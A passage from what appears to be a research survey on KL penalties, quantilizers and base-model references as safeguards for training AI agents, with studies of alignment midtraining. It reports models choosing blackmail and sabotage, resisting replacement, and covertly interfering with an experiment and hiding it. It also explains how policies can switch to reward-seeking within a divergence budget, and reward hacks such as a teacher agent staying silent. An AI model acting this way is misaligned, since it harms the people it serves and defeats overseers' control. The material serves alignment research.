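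Two results fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had attached good conduct to one character. Further reinforcement learning also reduced misconduct, which counts against the idea that rewards had caused it. But these results don't measure the pretraining prior, and training can reduce misconduct whatever its cause. A more direct test would be to run the base model in the same scenarios and see whether it chose blackmail about as often. If the explanation is right, a KL penalty towards the base model would pull the agent towards blackmail in these scenarios.

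Kutasov and colleagues measured misconduct in three kinds of scenario that offered the model an unethical way to reach its goal: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of runs on average. To reduce this, the team first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts from very similar scenarios, filtered so that the assistant always behaved well. The rate fell only to 15 percent.

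Next, they generated responses with instructions that encouraged the model to think about its values, then removed the instructions before training. The assistant acted just as well as before, but it now explained its reasons. Training on these responses cut misconduct to about 3 percent, and training on a larger set of 85 million tokens cut it to about 1 percent.

The researchers then reached a similar rate with only 3 million tokens of chat in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice but has no tools and takes no action. This result depended heavily on the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. When the researchers skipped this step, misconduct was 19 percent, barely better than with no extra training.

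Another experiment used documents instead of conversations. The team trained a model on texts about the constitution and fiction about AIs that behave well, then gave it ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the documents had nothing to do with the test scenarios. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, although that training also aimed at avoiding harm.

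Anthropic also added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to safety training chats in which a user makes a harmful request, leaving the request itself unchanged. The tools were never useful for the task, but models trained on a mixture that included these chats improved slightly faster on the agent scenarios. Because the tools and system prompts changed together, the experiment can't show how much the tool definitions alone contributed. The result suggests that a model can learn to treat the presence of tools as a sign that its usual norms don't apply, and that fairly superficial variety in training can weaken this habit.

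Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in the original test. A model that passes this test may still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios much like the test, also had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in simulated deployments. In one scenario, an agent at an AI laboratory had to run an experiment that might remove a model's ability to withdraw consent. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 and hid it in 11.

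The researchers designed the scenario to provoke such behaviour, so these aren't rates for ordinary work. But in these runs, a concern about welfare, which people have written about at length, carried over into tool calls. The norm that an employee who loses an argument should not secretly change the experiment carried over less reliably. Web text contains many conflicting norms, and a model can act on one and still do something its operators would consider harmful.

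### Explanations, examples and later training

These studies suggest that documents need not be a weaker source of norms than practised refusals. A refusal is often a stock phrase, and a model can learn when to produce it without learning much about the act it refuses. Norms learned from text that explains why an act is wrong may apply more widely. Anthropic's results support this, but they come from one company's models and mostly from its own tests.

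Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found something similar in open models. They wrote a specification of good conduct and trained models on documents that explained it, then on single-turn conversations that followed it. The models then acted as email agents with tools and could either accept being replaced or do harm to prevent it. Misconduct fell from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. Training on the documents or the conversations alone did not come close to these results. When the specification only stated rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own policies to justify harmful acts in 20 percent of cases. Adding the reasons for the rules reduced this to 2 percent.

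The main evidence against carry-over comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). OpenAI took a model about the size of o4-mini and trained copies on 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that behave either well or badly. It then trained each copy to reason about mathematics and code. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copy trained on good behaviour still did better. In tests where the models acted as agents, both copies performed about the same on average as a copy that had seen neither kind of document.

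The difference may come from the training that followed the documents. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, whereas Li and colleagues followed theirs with examples of good conduct, and Anthropic followed its documents with chat training that included some safety data. Documents may mainly help a model generalize from later examples, in which case they would do little on their own. The documents also differed in content. OpenAI used fictional scenarios in which an AI chooses well or badly, while the other two teams used texts that explained a set of principles in detail.

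Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, showed how easily later examples can also undo the effect. Their models assigned crews to trading ships, either by a charter of fair rules or by price. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter and price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that chose the cheapest crew against the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, although in conversation it described and endorsed the charter much as before.

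Only 164 examples, or two percent, showed which motive to prefer, because the other 8,028 fitted both. Training for agents could easily contain such examples, because completing a task sometimes earns more reward than following a rule. Fine-tuning on agent tasks can weaken a model's refusals even when the tasks are harmless. The ship experiment used single-turn choices instead of tool calls, but it produced the same split between stated norms and actions that *Mind the GAP* reported, and here the researchers knew exactly what caused it.

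Baines and colleagues also tested two rules that appeared in the documents but that no later example used. A 110-billion-parameter model followed them 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model not given the documents. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the rate rose only from 26 to 37 percent. The benefit was smaller still when the documents described the two rules without worked examples. This matters for a web-text prior because most norms in web text are descriptions with no matching tool call.

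### What this implies for base models

Nearly all these results come from models that developers had tuned as assistants, or that the researchers tuned before testing, so they provide little direct evidence about a raw web-text prior. When GPT-5.2 refuses in words but still makes the call, the failure shows the limits of its safety training, but it doesn't show whether a base model would make the call more or less often. Likewise, Anthropic's researchers designed and generated their successful documents for the purpose, whereas ordinary web text mixes ethical explanations with a lot of other material.

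Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closest to testing the prior itself. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them before any assistant training. In each question, they told the model it was an AI assistant, described a situation, and offered a good and a bad action. The bad action would help the AI keep its power or avoid a shutdown. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, so on average training left it with only a slight preference for the good action.

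Removing most text about AI lowered the figure to 31 percent. That model had still learned from what people write about how people should behave, so some of those norms may carry over to an AI character. Keeping all the text and adding about 1 percent of synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs lowered the figure to 9 percent. On questions with no matching documents, the same addition cut the rate from 40 to 6 percent. A small amount of text can therefore change a base model's choices considerably, and two web-text priors could lead to very different choices.

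But the models in these tests picked between two written descriptions and never produced a call. A reference supplies only the probability of writing each action, and, as in the coding studies, picking the right option is weak evidence of that probability. Researchers could test whether the probability reflects written norms by showing a base model a log that ends just before a forbidden call, with and without the rule that forbids it, and measuring how much the rule lowers the probability of the call.

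## What theory guarantees in unfamiliar situations and over long trajectories

Researchers can run such a test only on situations they think of in advance. A deployed agent will also meet tools and systems unlike anything in the reference's training text, and it may take thousands of steps before anyone checks its work. The theory of both problems mostly assumes that the reference learned from people the designer trusts, which makes it a better reference than a web-text prior. Weaknesses that appear even under this assumption will probably remain when the reference has learned from anyone who writes online.

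### Close to the imitator but far from the person

A designer would like to keep an agent close to a trusted person, but usually has only a model that predicts what that person would do. Cohen and colleagues proved that a policy can stay close to such an imitator and still be infinitely far from the person. Their counterexample needs only two outcomes. Suppose a trusted administrator never deletes a live database. The imitator has seen a limited number of examples and can't rule deletion out, so it gives deletion a probability of 1 percent. The agent's policy behaves exactly like the imitator. The three divergences are then

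KL(policy‖imitator) = 0

KL(administrator‖imitator) = ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats

KL(policy‖administrator) = ∞.

KL divergence can behave like this because, unlike ordinary distance, it doesn't obey the triangle inequality. With ordinary distance, if two towns are each within a mile of a third, they are within two miles of each other.

Developers train an imitator to predict a person by reducing the divergence of the person from the model. This divergence is large when the model gives too little probability to things the person does, but it rises very little when the model gives some probability to things the person never does. Reinforcement learning can then amplify those things, and the KL penalty compares the policy only with the model, not with the person.

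The divergence in the example is infinite because the administrator's probability of deletion is exactly zero. If the administrator deleted a live database once in a million times, the policy's divergence from the administrator would be only 0.08 nats, even though the policy would delete databases 10,000 times as often. Replacing the person with an imitator also weakens the guarantee for quantilizers, because the bound on harm is then a multiple of the imitator's rate of harm rather than the person's.

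### A switch after something new

The main theorem in the same paper concerns what an imitator predicts when something happens for the first time. The theorem uses an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical model of prediction from the 1960s. The imitator begins with every computer program that could be generating the person's actions and gives each one a prior weight of 2^(−n), where n is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs start with more weight. It raises the weight of programs that predicted the person's past actions well, and its own prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

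Suppose an event E happens for the first time, and pick any level of reward v below the best achievable. Cohen and colleagues proved that some policy earns more than v from then on, while its total divergence from the imitator stays below

Δ = K(goal) + K(event) + K(target) + d bits.

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a given object. The constant d covers the code for a search through possible plans and a few conditional statements. The target term is the description length of a single number, which is v multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The search uses this number to check whether a policy is good enough, and a slightly different v may give a number with a shorter description.

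The proof pairs each program in the mixture, such as one that predicts a careful administrator, with an altered version that copies it until E happens and then predicts the actions of a policy that earns more than v. The alteration adds at most Δ bits of code, so the altered program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Both programs make identical predictions until E happens, so data from before then cannot change the ratio of their weights. When E first happens, the altered programs together therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.

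The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The base-2 logarithm of the reward-seeking policy's probability divided by the imitator's is at most Δ, and so is its average under the reward-seeking policy, which is the KL divergence in bits. If Δ were 20 bits, a policy could switch to reward-seeking with a KL divergence of at most 13.9 nats from the imitator, however long it continued afterwards. The bound is the same even if every person the imitator learned from was careful.

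More training data helps little. The amount of data doesn't appear in the bound, and it matters only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the step number, because reaching step T is always new when it happens and some enormous numbers, such as 10 to the power of 1,000, have very short descriptions. A policy can also wait for a suitable event without using any of its KL budget, by imitating the reference until then.

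The theorem still applies under a stricter limit. The proof shows that the reward-seeking policy makes no action sequence more than 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator does, so it satisfies a quantilizer's cap with q = 2^−Δ. The quantilizer's cost bound still holds but is useless here, because the imitator itself seeks reward with probability at least 2^−Δ, and dividing that by q gives a limit of at least 1 on the probability of seeking reward.

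Cohen and colleagues also considered total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. They found it much worse than KL divergence. Under a total variation limit, only the highest-scoring actions gain probability, even when the reference is a perfect model of the trusted person. A limit of 0.01 lets a policy take the highest-scoring action 1 percent of the time when the person would never take it. Under a finite KL limit, the policy can't take an action that has zero probability under the reference. This protection means little for a language model, because the standard way of computing its probabilities gives every token a probability above zero.

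### New tools as unprecedented events

The appearance of a new tool is a simple, unprecedented event in the theorem's sense. It is simple because one line of code can check whether the tool list contains `purge_tenant`, and unprecedented because no document written before that tool existed shows anyone using it. Services launched after the model's training are new in this sense, as are most companies' internal tools. The circumstances can also be new, such as when an agent first receives an administrator's password or first works with nobody reading its output. In such cases, past behaviour is equally consistent with continuing as before and with changing from now on, so which one the imitator predicts depends only on its prior.

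That prior usually favours continuing the same behaviour. A language model will probably treat `purge_tenant` much like the deletion tools in its training data, and the idealized imitator also gives more weight to the simpler program without the switch. The theorem therefore gives only a minimum probability that an imitator will misbehave when it is given a new tool, not a prediction that it will. Reinforcement learning can then raise that probability.

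Nobody can calculate this minimum for a real model. Suppose the code for the goal, the event, the target and the search took 125 characters, or 1,000 bits. The switch could then require as much as 693 nats, and a budget of 20 nats might well prevent it. But a language model may represent a change of behaviour in far fewer bits than a program can. Web text contains many stories in which a machine turns against its owners, so a few words might make such a continuation likely.

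The penalty also depends on how capable the reference is. Solomonoff induction includes programs that plan perfectly, so after the switch, clever actions add no further penalty. A base model that plans badly assigns a low probability to each step of a clever plan, so each step adds to the penalty. By this reasoning, the guarantee weakens as base models improve, because a better predictor can predict a skilled reward-seeker more accurately.

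Solomonoff induction isn't computable, and a neural network doesn't keep a separate weight for every possible program. Training might remove the switching hypotheses or make some of them more likely. Cohen and colleagues defend the idealization as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and argue that if it fails, people should be wary of increasingly careful machine learning systems. Their argument is a good reason to test references on unfamiliar tools, but it doesn't show how often a current model would fail. In their experiment, a language model playing a teacher found a simple way to collect reward with little divergence from its reference, which was to stay silent. They say this result supports most of their argument but not the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple.

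### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proposes letting the imitator ask the person to choose when it is unsure. This imitator also has many models of the person, which it ranks by weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any remaining model gives, rather than an average. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

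Suppose three equally weighted models remain when the agent has to free disk space.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear old logs | 70% | 60% | 65% | 65% | 60% |
| Move files to another disk | 29.9% | 10% | 35% | 25% | 10% |
| Delete the database | 0.1% | 30% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 30% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would delete the database 10 percent of the time because one model assigns some probability to the person deleting it. The cautious imitator never deletes it, because another model assigns this zero probability. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

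If one of the remaining models is exactly right about the person, the lowest probability that these models assign can't exceed the person's own. Any policy within a given KL budget of the cautious imitator is then also within that budget of the person, even though KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. If α is less than δ times the correct model's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the correct model stays in the set throughout.

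The same rule handles the switching programs. When a new tool appears, the original programs give low probability to seeking reward, and any altered programs still in the set give low probability to ordinary work. The imitator therefore gives low probability to both and asks for help. An agent that uses the imitator as a reference must also be able to stop, because otherwise every action might have an infinite KL penalty.

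The guarantee protects strongly against actions the person being imitated would never take, but a policy can still use its KL budget to make that person's rare mistakes common. It also doesn't make a web-text prior a trusted reference, because even a perfect imitator of web authors would repeat their mistakes.

Asking for help has a cost, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved a limit on it. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, A is the number of possible actions and w is the correct model's prior weight, then

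expected sum of θₜ³ ≤ A α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

The sum is finite over an infinite run, so the probability of asking must eventually fall towards zero. The bound is very loose. In the researchers' toy example, an imitator learns to choose restaurant features for three clients of a travel agency. It considers 3¹², or 531,441, models of the person it imitates, and uses α = 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The imitator actually asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps. On average, three eighths of those steps needed a recommendation, so it asked for roughly 4 percent of the recommendations. Clients left if their recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes, but none left in 20 runs.

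The encouraging toy example had a correct model in the set and a person who always answered. No model of a real administrator is likely to be exactly right, and the researchers have no general method for setting α. They also bounded the probability of an event when the imitator acts, if that event is very unlikely when the person acts. This bound tightens only with a power of the logarithm of the event's rarity, so an event with a one-in-a-billion chance when the person acts could be much more likely when the imitator does.

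Nobody has found an efficient way to build this imitator at the scale of a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step towards it, but they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble might miss a plausible explanation of the data. Models trained on the same web text could easily make the same mistake about a new tool, and because they agreed, the agent wouldn't ask for help.

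### How divergence adds up

Even without new tools, a policy can diverge further from its reference over a long task. The KL divergence over a trajectory is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. A policy that diverges by an average of 0.001 nats per token is almost identical to its reference at each token, but over 100,000 tokens the total is 100 nats. Making an event certain when it has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference requires only ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats, in total over the trajectory.

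A total budget of 10 nats isn't enough to make that event certain, but it still allows a probability of about 0.76:

0.76 × ln(0.76 / 0.000001) + 0.24 × ln(0.24 / 0.999999) ≈ 10 nats.

Staying within 10 nats over 100,000 tokens would require an average of at most 0.0001 nats per token. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the same arithmetic for single turns, each a complete tool call or reply. A cap of δ on each token allows up to Lδ over a turn of L tokens, so the cap per token has to be the limit for the whole turn divided by L. They compare successive versions of a policy during training rather than a policy and a fixed reference.

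A developer can't simply choose a tiny divergence budget, because useful changes also use some of it. At the earlier figure of about 3 nats for each well-formed tool call, 30 calls would use 90 nats. The real total will often be lower, since a base model can pick up the format from earlier calls in the same log. But a budget large enough for even a few such changes can also be large enough for a rare and harmful action, and the total divergence doesn't show whether it came from the useful changes or the harmful action.

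Most training uses a penalty on divergence instead of a fixed budget, and the length of the task matters there too. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and each nat of divergence reduces the reward by 0.01. If a policy always fakes success with a trick that the reference would use one time in a million, the penalty is about 0.14, well below the reward. Doing the task honestly may require hundreds of small departures from the reference, and their total penalty can easily be higher.

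### Quantilizing trajectories or single steps

A quantilizer can also be applied to a long task either as a whole or step by step. If it ranks whole trajectories and samples from the best tenth, no trajectory becomes more than 10 times as likely as under the reference. If it instead ranks the possible actions at each step and samples from the best tenth, each action can become up to 10 times as likely. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so a 20-step trajectory can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely.

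The larger factor applies to harm that needs many unusual actions in a row. If each step instead carries the same small chance of harm whatever came before, as when an agent works through 20 unrelated tickets, quantilizing each step raises the expected number of harmful steps by at most a factor of 10. On a real server, earlier steps usually change what later ones can do. Obtaining a password, turning off the backups and then clearing a disk can do much more damage on one server than the same three actions would on separate machines.

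A designer could restore the factor of 10 by choosing q separately for each step, but 20 steps would require q = 0.89, so the quantilizer would discard only the worst 11 percent of actions at each step. For 1,000 steps, it could discard only about 0.2 percent at each step.

Quantilizing whole trajectories keeps the better guarantee but is hard to do outside a simulation. The obvious method, best-of-N sampling, runs about ten complete trajectories and keeps the best one. On a live server, the rejected trajectories would already have deleted files or sent emails. This method also raises the success rate by at most a factor of 10, which is little help with the base models in the coding studies that solved no tasks.

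Carey avoided some of these difficulties by starting from recordings of people playing. In the experiments with flawed game scores, the quantilizer chose the recorded episodes with the best total scores, and a neural network learned to imitate them. The network still picked actions one step at a time, so copying mistakes could take it to positions that the recordings didn't cover. The theoretical guarantee covers the ideal quantilizer, not the network. Video pinball was the only one of the three games that met the conditions for the guarantee, yet it was one of the two where imitation did better.

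Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, completed a different extension to sequential decisions, which assumes that the hidden cost depends on which states an agent visits. The policy with the best guarantee then maximizes its reward minus a penalty proportional to the largest ratio between how often it visits any state and how often the reference does. Kosoy proved that an algorithm can find this policy exactly in time polynomial in the size of the problem, which includes a complete list of states and transition probabilities. For a language agent whose state is everything it has read and written so far, the number of possible states grows exponentially with the length of the text, so the algorithm isn't practical.

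### Similar actions, different states

Kosoy's penalty compares the states that two policies reach, because small differences in their actions can accumulate. Suppose an agent looks after a server. Each hour, it either clears a gigabyte of temporary files or postpones the job, in which case the disk gains a gigabyte. The reference policy postpones half the time, and the agent's policy postpones 55 percent of the time. The divergence is only 0.005 nats per hour, but after 1,000 hours the agent's policy has added an average of 100 gigabytes to the disk. The reference policy adds at least that much in fewer than one run in 1,000.

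*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes in which the score gave too much weight to the price of insulin. One policy chose doses close to the reference's but tended to give slightly less insulin, and the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. The paper also proves that, in general, almost all penalties on differences in action probabilities fail to guarantee an improvement in the true reward.

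Ren and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much a training update improves an agent, which also depends on the number of turns. The bound subtracts a penalty for the different histories that the new policy will reach, and this penalty grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the update changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most one percentage point in each turn, the penalty is at most 0.076 for 20 turns but almost 8 for 200. Since no change in reward can exceed 1, the bound for 200 turns doesn't guarantee any improvement, although the update might still improve the agent.

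Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalizing differences in occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. For any reward function, a policy's total reward depends only on its occupancy measure, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same true reward, even if nobody can write that reward down.

They also replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence,

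χ²(μ‖μ₀) = Σ μ(s,a) ( μ(s,a)/μ₀(s,a) − 1 ),

where μ and μ₀ are the occupancy measures of the policy and the reference. This is the average ratio between them, minus one, and it restricts rare harm much more than KL divergence does. Take the earlier reference that does harm once in 100,000 tasks, and set each limit just high enough to allow any quantilizer with q = 0.01.

| Limit | Quantity limited | Highest rate of harm allowed |
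|---|---|---|
| 100 | Largest ratio | 0.1% |
| χ² of 99 | Average ratio, minus one | 3.1% |
| KL of 4.6 nats | Average logarithm of the ratio | 46% |

Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee starts from a score that has a correlation of r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference visits. The improvement in each is measured in standard deviations under the reference. The guarantee is

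true improvement ≥ (1/r) × ( score improvement − √((1 − r²) χ²) ).

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the last term is 0.6. If the policy's score improves by 0.9 standard deviations, the true reward improves by at least 0.375. If χ² rises to 4 while the score improves by only 1.1, the right-hand side becomes negative, so the bound no longer guarantees any improvement. The policy must also avoid every combination of state and action that the reference never reaches, because the correlation gives no information about those combinations.

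This guarantee covers the average true reward and depends on knowing r, which is hard to estimate when harm is rare. In the disk example, gigabytes freed might track the true reward closely across 1,000 ordinary clean-ups. If one clean-up in 100,000 destroys a company's records, a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly miss it, but that loss could account for most of the variance in the true reward and make the real correlation much lower.

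### Experiments with occupancy penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, glucose control, a small grid world and chatbot replies. In the traffic task, the score was average speed, and a policy trained without a penalty learned to block the on-ramps so that cars on the highway could move freely. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method.

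| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Score only, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

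Both penalties prevented the worst results. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the action penalty only kept the policy near the reference's level, while the occupancy penalty brought glucose control close to what training on the true reward achieved. But in the traffic task, a chi-squared penalty on states alone scored −2.18, well below the ordinary action penalty. The researchers also used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength, which a designer couldn't do in practice.

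The chatbot test gives no evidence for occupancy penalties, because each task was a single reply, and occupancy and action penalties are the same when there is only one decision. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ once developers train language agents over several turns or with tools, but they didn't test such an agent.

Occupancy is also harder to measure than action probabilities. A language model computes the probability of each token it writes, but there is no formula for how often it reaches a given state. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the reference's. If the discriminator is accurate, the ratio between the policy's and the reference's frequencies can be calculated from its output.

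Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) later found in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that policies trained this way still visited states that the reference rarely or never reached. The original method updated the discriminator only a few times for each policy update, so it hadn't learned to recognize these visits. Training it for longer reduced the visits considerably. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the discriminator detected no such visits, but the researchers acknowledge that it may have missed rare ones.

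Liu and colleagues also proved that the discriminator's error, apart from a constant term, shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the part that shrinks takes 16 times as much data. Their bound is on the error averaged over states the reference visits, so it does little to limit the error in the rare states where a mistake matters most.

Their own method trains the policy for the worst case among all reward functions that have the assumed correlation with the score. The resulting policies did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' on worst-case reward and stayed competitive on true reward. The worst-case figures leave out trajectories that reached places the reference never visited, because the worst possible reward there has no lower limit. The researchers separately report how often that happened, which may matter more than the worst-case figures to a designer worried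 about unfamiliar situations.

### What counts as a state for a software agent

To use occupancy for a software agent, we have to decide what counts as a state. Ren and colleagues use the whole history at the start of each turn, which is mathematically convenient but loses much of the benefit of comparing states. If two agents delete the same directory, one with `rm -rf` and the other with `rm -r -f`, their histories differ from then on even though their servers are identical. Long histories almost never repeat exactly, so a discriminator would have to learn which differences matter. It might learn to recognize the policy by its writing style rather than by what it did to the server.

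The server's actual condition would be a better state, but it is enormous, and an agent sees only part of it. Files, databases, permissions and remote services can change without appearing in the text. A developer could record a summary, such as how many files the agent deleted, which permissions it changed and how full the disk is. Differences in spelling would no longer matter, and slow changes such as a disk filling up would become visible. But the developer has to know which facts to include. If the summary records that the agent deleted 41 gigabytes of files but not whether they belonged to a live database, a routine clean-up and the loss of that database are recorded as the same state.

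A base model also makes a poor reference if it rarely finishes a task. Its trajectories would mostly end in half-edited files and repeated commands, so a policy that completed the work would reach states the reference never reached. The guarantee doesn't apply in those states, and a well-trained discriminator would penalize success as heavily as equally unfamiliar harm. Recordings of competent people or agents would cover more useful states, but a developer would have to collect them in systems similar to the one the agent will use.

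## What training runs with and without a reference show

In theory, a policy can change its behaviour completely within a moderate KL budget, because switching to a simple pattern uses the budget only once. Cohen and colleagues tested this by training a language model to play a teacher. Their experiment is the closest direct test of a raw base model as a safety reference, although it involved dialogue without tools.

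### A teacher that learned to stay silent

In the experiment, a teacher and a student take turns in a written transcript. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B writes the student's lines and also serves as the reference for the teacher's. After each student reply, a small classifier rates how positive the reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and the teacher agent receives that rating as its reward. The episode ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens.

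The researchers first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty for each nat of divergence, but couldn't find a workable strength. Once the agent discovered a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this also kept the agent from learning. They therefore built a hard limit into the policy, which tracks how much of the episode's KL budget remains and chooses how much to use on the next token. Three runs had a total budget of 10 nats and three had 20 nats. The researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run, in which the agent had learned little.

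With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The classifier scores an empty student reply as neutral, at 0.5, and empty replies are short. Suppose a friendly exchange takes 40 tokens and earns the full 1 point. If a silent exchange takes 8 tokens, five of them fit in the same space and earn 2.5 points. The agent used much of its budget in the first few replies to establish the silence. After that, the base model itself predicted more empty lines, so continuing used very little of the budget. The agent also used some of it on a one-time switch from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too little to switch the spacing or guarantee silence, but the agent used almost all of it on the same strategy, with moderate success.

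GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It preferred the base model's teacher to the 10-nat agent in 84.7 percent of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent in 88.7 percent. It preferred the 10-nat agent to the 20-nat agent in 82.3 percent.

The researchers doubled the episode length to 512 tokens without changing the total budgets, which halved the average divergence allowed per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the limit per token was tighter. A longer episode leaves more time after the switch, when empty replies add little divergence. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think about total divergence rather than divergence per token.

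A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the reference produces it about once in 22,000 tries. The researchers doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations. They infer that the agent was further from the source of the training data than from the model trained on that data. This inference depends on what the data contained. Web text includes worksheets and templates with speakers' names followed by blank lines, so empty lines may be more common in written dialogue than silence is in classrooms. In that case, the model would have predicted its text accurately and still been a poor guide to how teachers behave.

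The experiment used one reward and only a few runs, and in the worst outcome the teacher was rude. The same model also wrote the student's lines, so the agent could draw it into a repetitive pattern. Such a pattern may be harder to sustain with a shell, which returns whatever a program prints.

### Why developers began dropping the penalty

In 2025, many developers stopped using a fixed reference when they trained models to reason. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, gave an influential explanation. It builds on GRPO, which samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO normally penalises KL divergence from a frozen reference model. DAPO removes this penalty on the grounds that it is unnecessary for a model learning to reason at length, which has to move far from its starting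 point, whereas a model trained for chat should stay close.

DAPO also replaced the usual learned reward model, which is open to reward hacking, with a rule that checks the final answer. DAPO rewrote its mathematics questions so that every answer was an integer. A program that compares two integers is hard to fool, so there is much less need for a reference as a safeguard. This is less true of agents, because an agent can pass a test suite by copying the published fix.

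Starting from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B and allowing answers of up to 20,480 tokens, DAPO scored 50 percent on a mathematics competition, while ordinary GRPO scored 30 percent. The paper attributes the improvement step by step to other changes and does not test the KL term separately. The result shows that training can succeed without a fixed reference, but it does not show what the reference would have prevented.

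Several developers of tool-using models also trained without a KL penalty. In *Reducing Cognitive Overhead in Tool Use via Multi-Small-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one small model to solve mathematics problems with Python and another to summarize the programs' output. They removed the KL term so the models could adapt more freely to the required format and rewards, and report comparable performance without it. In *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) present the standard objective for agents, which includes a penalty for diverging from a frozen reference, but set the penalty's weight to zero.

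In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) compared runs with and without the KL penalty. Their agents played Twenty Questions, in which a player has up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify a secret word. The penalty had no noticeable effect on how often the agents found the training words, so the researchers left it out.

This may be because the penalty had little to preserve. Before reinforcement learning, the agents had already been trained on winning games played by a stronger model. Before that training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model won none of its test games and the 4-billion-parameter model won 5 percent, so any competence in the starting policy came mostly from the recorded games rather than from the web-text prior. The researchers argue that web text is a poor source for this skill because a question posted online doesn't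 record what the person asking already knew. They also trained only a small set of added weights, which may have limited how much the model could change.

Other developers have kept the penalty. In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions about images by searching the web, with up to 75 rounds of tool use and 128,000 tokens of context. Their objective includes a KL penalty whose strength can change between stages, but they don't compare runs with and without it. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0001.

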